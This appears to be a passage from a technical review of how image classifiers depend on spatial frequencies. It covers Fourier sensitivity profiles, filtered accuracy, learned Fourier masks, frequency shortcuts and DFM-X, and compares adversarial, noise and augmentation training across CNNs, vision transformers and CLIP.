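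Added noise and missing frequencies also have different effects on large models. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, two InternVL 3 models lost more accuracy to noise in selected frequency bands than in a test with filtered images. Filtered accuracy is also an imperfect measure, because a heavily filtered image looks unlike the training photographs, and a network may fail on it even if the remaining frequencies contain enough information.

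### Measuring sensitivity with gradients

Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo measure Fourier sensitivity from the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. They prove that the Fourier transform of this gradient is also the gradient with respect to the image's Fourier coefficients. This follows from the chain rule, provided the transform preserves the ℓ2 norm. For each of 1,000 validation images, the program then does the following:

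1. It computes the gradient and averages it over the three colour channels.
2. It takes the Fourier transform and squares the magnitude of each coefficient, which gives the power.
3. It adds up the power in each ring of the spectrum, where ring k holds the coefficients at distance k from the centre.
4. It divides by the total power, leaving out frequency zero:

P_k = (power in ring k) / (power in all rings)

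The network's sensitivity profile is the average of P_k over the images. It contains only relative values, so a network that becomes ten times less sensitive at every frequency keeps the same profile. Outer rings also contain more coefficients (in a 32×32 image, ring 12 has about six times as many as ring 2), so a gradient with equal power in every coefficient would seem concentrated in fine detail. Averaging the colour channels can also hide sensitivity to coloured stripes, because gradients of opposite sign cancel. These limitations matter less when comparing networks on the same dataset.

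A network's sensitivity to different frequencies depends strongly on the dataset. Ordinary networks are most sensitive to high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and to low frequencies on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. On ImageNet, they are sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, especially middle ones. Sensitivity also varies with architecture. Among ImageNet models, Inception v3 is more sensitive to low frequencies, while a vision transformer is sensitive to middle and high ones.

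Adversarial training moves the peak in sensitivity to low frequencies on all three datasets for which Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo show a comparison. Training with Gaussian noise shifts the sensitivity profile only slightly in that direction. Training on Stylized ImageNet, whose repainted images have misleading textures, also increases sensitivity to low frequencies.

They also found that gradient-based attacks concentrate their energy at the frequencies where the network is most sensitive, so Kuiper's attack spectra indirectly measure the sensitivity of a network trained with AFA. The attacks on that network moved towards the middle of the spectrum, which suggests that AFA changed the network's relative sensitivity to different frequencies and did not just make it tolerate strong waves.

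### Noise tolerance and filtered accuracy

Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo also measured accuracy after removing all frequencies beyond a given radius from the centre of the spectrum. The table shows accuracy in per cent for ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. At radius 5, fewer than a tenth of the coefficients remain. The regularised networks in the last three rows were trained with an extra loss term that controls their sensitivity.

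| Training | Unfiltered | Radius 11 | Radius 7 | Radius 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9 | 78.1 | 24.9 | 18.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 94.5 | 84.4 | 32.4 | 19.5 |
| Adversarial | 81.6 | 80.2 | 76.1 | 67.5 |
| Regularised towards low frequencies | 87.1 | 86.2 | 84.4 | 78.3 |
| Regularised towards high frequencies | 93.5 | 76.4 | 34.5 | 25.1 |
| Regularised towards all frequencies | 87.9 | 85.0 | 69.3 | 45.0 |

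Gaussian noise training raises accuracy by 6 points under the mildest filter but by only 1 point under the strongest. In the 2019 heat maps, however, it greatly reduced the error under high-frequency waves. The two experiments used different architectures, but together they suggest that noise training mostly makes a network tolerate noise in fine detail, and that the network still relies on that detail. Adversarial training changes the network more deeply on CIFAR-10, since the network keeps most of its accuracy without high frequencies.

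The result is different on larger images. On a 25-class subset of ImageNet, when only frequencies up to radius 20 are kept, accuracy is 54.2% for the standard network, 54.3% for the adversarially trained one and 36.7% for the noise-trained one. Adversarial training makes ImageNet networks more sensitive to low frequencies, but not noticeably better at classifying images from those frequencies alone. A change in which frequencies a network is sensitive to is therefore not enough to show that it has learned to recognise objects from different frequencies.

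Another test cuts images into squares and shuffles them, which keeps local texture but breaks up the overall shape. With four squares on CIFAR-10, accuracy is 66.5% for the standard network and 62.9% for the noise-trained one, but 45.2% for the adversarially trained one. The noise-trained network therefore seems to rely on local detail mostly as the standard one does.

### Changing sensitivity directly

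The regulariser adds a penalty on the sensitivity profile to the usual training loss:

L = cross-entropy + λ · R

To favour low frequencies on images N pixels wide, R is the sum of P_k over all rings beyond N/6. Other versions penalise everything outside the middle or the high frequencies. The version for all frequencies uses

R = Σ P_k · log P_k, with k from 1 to N/2

where the shares P_k are taken over these rings only. R is lowest when every ring has the same share, so the penalty encourages sensitivity across the spectrum. Each update needs an extra backward pass, because R itself depends on a gradient.

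The heat maps changed as intended. Networks regularised towards low or middle frequencies made most of their errors under waves in the same range, and networks regularised towards all frequencies were sensitive to waves throughout the spectrum. Using all frequencies evenly therefore doesn't make a network resistant to all waves, because the penalty sets each frequency range's share of the sensitivity but not the total.

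Spreading the sensitivity lowers clean accuracy from 94.9% to 87.9% on CIFAR-10, where fine detail is especially useful, but raises it from 84.6% to 88.5% on the ImageNet subset. On that subset, it also raises accuracy on mild fog from 44.6% to 59.7%, while adversarial training lowers it to 13.7%. But doubling λ reduces accuracy on fog to 40.5%, below the standard network's 44.6%, so the benefit depends on tuning λ carefully.

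### Learned Fourier masks

Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*, look for the smallest set of frequencies that preserves a trained network's performance. They freeze the network and multiply each image's Fourier coefficients by a mask M, giving a filtered image x̄. The program then adjusts the mask to minimise

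Σ exp{[loss(x̄) − loss(x)]²} + λ·‖M‖₁

The first term penalises any change in the loss, and the second pushes unneeded entries of the mask towards zero. The mask thus shows which frequencies are sufficient, as filtered accuracy does, but the program rather than the experimenter selects them.

The experiments used VGG11, an older convolutional network, and 6,644 greyscale images from five ImageNet classes. The mask for an adversarially trained network put more weight on low frequencies than the mask for an ordinary network, though the difference depended on orientation. Training on randomly resized images also moved weight toward low frequencies, while random rotation moved it toward high ones. Random shifts of the image had a mixed effect at low and middle frequencies.

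These results show that even augmentations not defined by frequency can change which frequencies a network relies on. AugMix includes rotations and shifts, so it may have this effect before AugSVF adds any waves. But Karantzas and colleagues tested no spectral augmentation, and their small experiment may not predict the effect on larger networks.

They also learned a separate mask for each image. These masks kept very few frequencies, and the filtered images looked like textures that people could not recognise, yet the network still classified them correctly. When the images contained only the frequencies the masks had removed, people could recognise the objects, but the network's accuracy dropped by about 45%.

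Filtering an attacked image with the mask learned from its clean original restored the network's accuracy. Karantzas and colleagues conclude that the masks contain the frequencies the network's performance depends on. However, the program uses the correct label to fit each mask, and the researchers found that a linear classifier can identify the class from the mask alone. A mask may therefore push an image towards the correct class as well as select the useful frequencies. The masks for whole datasets avoid this problem because the same mask applies to every image.

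### Frequency shortcuts

A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies that a model uses to recognise a class instead of the object's other features. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) first studied how shortcuts arise in artificial images. They divided the spectrum into four bands and created datasets in which one class had frequencies from a single band. A ResNet-18 learned that class first, whether its band was the lowest, the highest or in between. So early in training, the network learned whatever distinguished the classes most easily.

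*What Do Neural Networks Learn in Image Classification? A Frequency Shortcut Perspective* uses ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. It removes each frequency in turn from the images of a class and measures how much the loss rises. The 5% of frequencies with the largest effect form the class's dominant frequency map. All test images are then filtered to keep only these frequencies. The frequencies count as a shortcut if the network still recognises most images of the class but also assigns many other images to it.

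The table shows results for three classes from ResNet-18 networks trained with different augmentations. The first number is the percentage of the class's filtered images that the network classified correctly. The second is the percentage of filtered images from other classes that it assigned to the class.

| Training | Zebra | Container ship | Siamese cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80 / 12 | 54 / 19 | 80 / 4 |
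| AutoAugment | 26 / 1 | 18 / 6 | 22 / 1 |
| AugMix | 16 / 1 | 88 / 24 | 34 / 3 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 6 / 0 | 6 / 6 | 98 / 55 |

AutoAugment weakens the shortcuts for all three classes. AugMix weakens the zebra shortcut but strengthens the one for container ships, and Stylized ImageNet replaces both with a strong shortcut for Siamese cats. A vision transformer tested with the frequency maps from the Stylized ImageNet network still recognised 82% of the cats and 92% of the ships, so the shortcuts are not specific to convolutional networks.

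Another possible explanation for the 55% for Siamese cats is that the network labels strange-looking images "Siamese cat" by default. Many other filtered images would then get that label even if the retained frequencies did not resemble a cat. Testing with random frequency sets of the same size would help distinguish this default from a real shortcut.

Weakening a shortcut also does not guarantee that the network learns shape instead. Wang and colleagues tested whether networks trained on zebras would classify drawings, paintings and other renditions of horses as zebras. The standard and AugMix networks did so for only 3% of the images, and the AutoAugment network for none. This is weak evidence about zebra recognition, though, because a horse without stripes is not a zebra and the networks could also choose "ox".

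None of these augmentations is spectral, so the effect of sine waves or random filters on shortcuts is still untested. A shortcut map on a 224×224 image contains about 2,500 coefficients, and a single added wave changes only two of them. Zebras have more energy than other classes at middle and high frequencies. Replacing the amplitude spectrum, as APR does, should disrupt a shortcut based on such energy differences much more than adding one wave would, but the network could still learn a shortcut based on phase.

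### DFM-X

Wang, Brune and colleagues (2023), in *DFM-X*, try to remove shortcuts by giving the dominant frequencies of one class to images of the others. They first compute a map for each CIFAR-10 class with an ordinary ResNet-18. During training, the program picks a fixed share of the images and filters each with the map of a randomly chosen different class:

x_aug = IDFT[map(other class) · DFT(x)]

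The image keeps its original label. If the network has learned to recognise trucks from certain frequencies, it is now also trained on images of cats and ships that contain only those frequencies. The presence of those frequencies no longer identifies a truck, so the network should need other evidence.

DFM-X raises a ResNet-34's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 79.8% to 82.3% when it filters 30% of the images. Adding it to AugMix raises accuracy from 83.7% to 86.4%. The smaller ResNet-18 gains only 1.1 points when DFM-X filters half of the images alongside AugMix, and its mean corruption error (mCE) rises slightly. For this network, DFM-X lowers the error on noise but increases it on blur, weather and digital corruptions. This looks more like better noise tolerance than broader use of the spectrum.

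Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to learning from more frequencies, but they did not measure the shortcuts again after training or compare DFM-X with random masks of the same size. If random masks worked as well, the benefit would come from training on incomplete spectra, not from targeting the shortcuts. The maps were also computed on test images, which leaks some information about the test set into training.

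### Shortcuts in ImageNet models

Testing one frequency at a time can miss frequencies that matter only in combination. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, therefore test groups of frequencies. They divide the spectrum into large patches, try many random combinations of patches and keep those with the lowest loss for each class. They then repeat the search within these combinations using smaller patches, until about 5% of the frequencies remain.

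On ImageNet-10, this search found strong shortcuts in six classes, while the older method found only two. For airliners, the network recognised 88% of the images from the new frequency set but 8% from the old one. AutoAugment appeared to remove shortcuts, but the older method may have missed their replacements, so that result needs a new test.

On the full ImageNet, both convolutional networks and transformers learned frequency shortcuts. In the most extreme case, a ResNet-18 recognised 66% of ordinary window-screen images but 94% of those images when they were filtered to keep only the dominant frequencies. The other frequencies apparently interfered with the network's recognition of the screen's texture.

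Shortcuts did not always reduce robustness. The models were more accurate on shortcut classes than on other classes in ImageNet-C, where textures mostly survive, but less accurate on them in ImageNet-R, where drawings and sculptures change the texture. Part of the advantage on ImageNet-C may exist because shortcut classes are easier to recognise in any form. CCT had the most shortcuts of the four models tested, yet it reached 57.7% on ImageNet-C, compared with 48.9% for a ResNet-50 with similar clean accuracy, so a model can have strong frequency shortcuts and still achieve good corruption accuracy.

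### Transformers and large pretrained models

Recent measurements find that large pretrained models are also more sensitive to some frequencies than others. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) examines CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP's loss gradient has substantial power at middle and high frequencies, and noise in those bands changes its internal features more than low-frequency noise does. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compares the spectra of successful attacks on ImageNet models and finds that an ordinary ViT-B/16 relied more on middle frequencies than an adversarially trained model did. Both results resemble the earlier sensitivity profile for a vision transformer.

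In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), filtering out either high or low frequencies made vision-language models change their answers. Their preference for the original answer weakened gradually, starting well before the answer changed, which suggests that they combine evidence from many frequencies.

Ordinary fine-tuning may do little to change a model's use of frequencies. Cui, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HAFI-VLM*, arranged the features of each image patch in their original grid and measured how much of their energy was at low, middle and high frequencies. CLIP, DINOv2 and a transformer trained on labels each had a distinct pattern across layers, which barely varied between six test sets. Training all of a vision encoder's weights on questions about text in images also left its pattern nearly unchanged.

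But the frequencies of a feature grid describe how features vary from patch to patch, not which image frequencies produced them. For example, fine stripes inside every patch could produce a uniform feature grid. Cui and colleagues tested a new task rather than augmentation, so their result does not show that a model would keep its preferences if training disturbed the frequencies it uses.

*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) provides evidence that adversarial fine-tuning, a stronger pressure, can change which frequencies a network relies on. After fine-tuning, CLIP's first-layer filters were stronger at low frequencies and about the same or weaker at high frequencies. The regions the model attended to also depended less on the image content. Fine-tuning therefore changed how the network processes images from the first layers onwards, not just its final decision.

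Kitessa and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, tested how well a linear model could predict an image's energy in 12 frequency bands from CLIP and DINOv2 features. The linear model did best with features from the intermediate layers and worse with the final output. A robust network's features could therefore still contain high-frequency information that its predictions no longer depend on, so this method cannot replace a test of sensitivity or filtered accuracy.

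### Whether augmentation changes what networks learn

The evidence that a method actually changes what a network relies on is strongest for adversarial training. It shifts sensitivity and learned masks towards low frequencies, alters CLIP's early filters and, on CIFAR-10, lets a network classify heavily filtered images. Visual augmentations also change learned features, weakening some shortcuts and strengthening others. Networks trained in either way still rely on some features more than others.

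The evidence suggests that training with random noise mostly makes networks more tolerant of perturbations. On CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise training greatly improves the heat map but barely changes the sensitivity profile or accuracy under the strongest filter. On the ImageNet subset, it lowers accuracy under strong filtering from 54% to 37%, so the network seems to rely even more on the fine detail that the filter removes. Sine-wave training could have a similar effect, because it also adds patterns unrelated to the image. However, Kuiper's attack spectra suggest that AFA changes sensitivity somewhat. A stronger wave at one frequency may also do more than faint noise at every frequency to encourage a network to use other frequencies.

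A model can also resist noise at a frequency by not using that frequency. *The Shape of Events* reports that one model is still vulnerable to low- and middle-frequency noise, and attributes this to the model's use of those bands to find edges. The model is more robust at high frequencies, which it presumably needs less. A network that used every frequency equally would have to tolerate noise at all of them.

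No one seems to have applied all three measurements to networks trained with AugSVF, AFA, PRIME or APR. A useful experiment would be to train a network with each method, using the same architecture and amount of computation, and compare their heat maps, absolute sensitivity in each colour channel, and accuracy under low-pass and high-pass filters. If training with sine waves only makes a network tolerate them, its heat map should improve while its accuracy on filtered images stays close to that of an ordinary network. If the training also broadens the features the network uses, accuracy should rise on images that lack the frequencies ordinary networks rely on.
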